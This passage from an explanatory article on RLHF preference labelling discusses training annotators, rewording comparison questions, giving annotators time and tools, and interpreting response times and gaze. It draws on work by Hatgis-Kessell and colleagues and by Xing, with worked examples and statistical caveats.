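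This method requires several questions instead of one. It also works only if annotators act on the probabilities they report, which people in the jelly bean experiments may not have done. It is therefore best reserved for comparisons that have serious consequences and depend on a few checkable claims.

### Training annotators and rewording the question

Developers can also try to get annotators to choose by the rule that the learning system assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these rewards and therefore knew what the labels should reveal.

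Participants compared short stretches of driving, which can sensibly be judged by the points earned so far or by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. On path A, it moves three squares away and collects three coins, for a total of 0. On path B, it moves three squares closer and collects none, for a total of −3. Path A has earned more so far, but the vehicle can finish with 37 points after path A and 40 after path B. Path B therefore shows the better decisions, and path A has a regret of 3. A system that assumes annotators add up the points so far will misinterpret the choices of annotators who judge by regret.

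When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people either the points or the regret of each path, people's preferences followed the number shown more closely. Developers could not do this in practice because they would already have to know the reward. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also made their preferences follow it more closely in the same game, with ten people in each group. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in adding up points led to worse ones, even though people had followed the rule. People carried over only the simpler rule, adding up points, to a second game with different rewards. People trained in regret said they found it harder to stay focused.

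Rewording the question is much cheaper. The effects were smaller and less predictable.

| Question | What it should encourage | Effect on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Nothing in particular | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Adding up the points so far | Small, significant shift as intended |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Judging by regret | No significant shift |
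| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Judging by points so far and prospects afterwards | Significant shift towards judging by regret instead |

The researchers asked the last question in a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle at random. A good decision can have an unlucky result there, so judging by regret and judging by prospects can give different answers.

Only nine or ten people answered each question, and the significance tests compared individual labels. If ten people give 50 labels each and each person's labels correlate with one another at 0.1, the 500 labels are about as informative as 85 independent ones. The results are good evidence that wording can matter, but a developer should test a new question on more people before relying on it.

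Annotators can also follow an instruction and still judge badly. Asking people who compare chatbot answers "Which answer contains fewer errors?" would tell them what to look for, but someone who cannot find the errors may still choose the more fluent answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted labels that the algorithm would interpret correctly and were not trying to remove biases. Rewording the question and training annotators are the right remedy when annotators understand the task differently from the developer.

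### Giving annotators time and tools

When annotators understand the question but miss the important difference, they need more time or better tools. Xing's lower bound gives the minimum number of labels needed to identify the better of two answers that differ by 1. Raising attention from β = 0.1 to β = 0.5 cuts that minimum from about 325 to 14. If the number needed in practice falls by a similar ratio, a careful label could cost twenty times as much as a quick one and still be worth buying.

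Xing does not test how much extra time would raise β, and the gain will depend on the task. Ten minutes and a search engine may be enough to check a date, but not to judge a legal argument in an unfamiliar field. Tools can also introduce errors. If all annotators read critiques by the same language model, and the model consistently misses one kind of mistake, their labels will share its bias. A developer can test whether the new conditions help annotators find more of the errors that an expert has planted in a set of pairs.

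### What response times and gaze can add

Extra time is expensive, so it would help to know which comparisons need it. Xing used the tilted-bar experiment to look for information that could distinguish pairs of options with nearly equal value from pairs whose difference is hard to see.

Xing measured the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The experiment was symmetrical, so a person was about as likely to choose the left bar when the difference was large as when it was small. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

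Although 0.035 bits is far more than the choice provides, it is still very little compared with the 2 bits needed to identify one of the four possible sizes if all are equally likely. A developer would have to combine many response times to judge the size of a difference.

For a given true difference, each extra second a person looked at one bar was also associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as the 1.14 associated with one step in the true difference. Looking longer may have made people favour a bar, but they may also have looked longer at the bar they were already about to choose. Developers therefore should not simply subtract the effect of gaze, because this could remove part of the preference.

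Response times may mean something different when people read text. People can see both bars at a glance, but an annotator has to read an answer before judging it. At 240 words a minute, an extra 200 words take 50 seconds, far longer than the 0.8 seconds that separated the easiest and hardest choices between bars. Annotators also differ in reading speed, take breaks and look things up.

The relation between time and difficulty could reverse. With the bars, a quick response usually meant a large, obvious difference. An annotator who chooses the longer answer without checking its claims will also respond quickly, even if the answers differ in an important way that is hard to see. A careful annotator may take ten minutes to find the error and then have a very strong preference. A system that treated quick responses as a sign of strong preferences would give the shortcut more weight than the careful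 judgement.

Response times are easy to record, so developers can test what a quick response indicates on a particular task. They could mix in pairs of answers of equal length that differ only in a planted error, and compare each annotator's times with that person's usual reading speed. If annotators who miss the error respond faster than those who find it, developers have a reason to give ordinary pairs that got a quick response to someone else, with more time to check them.
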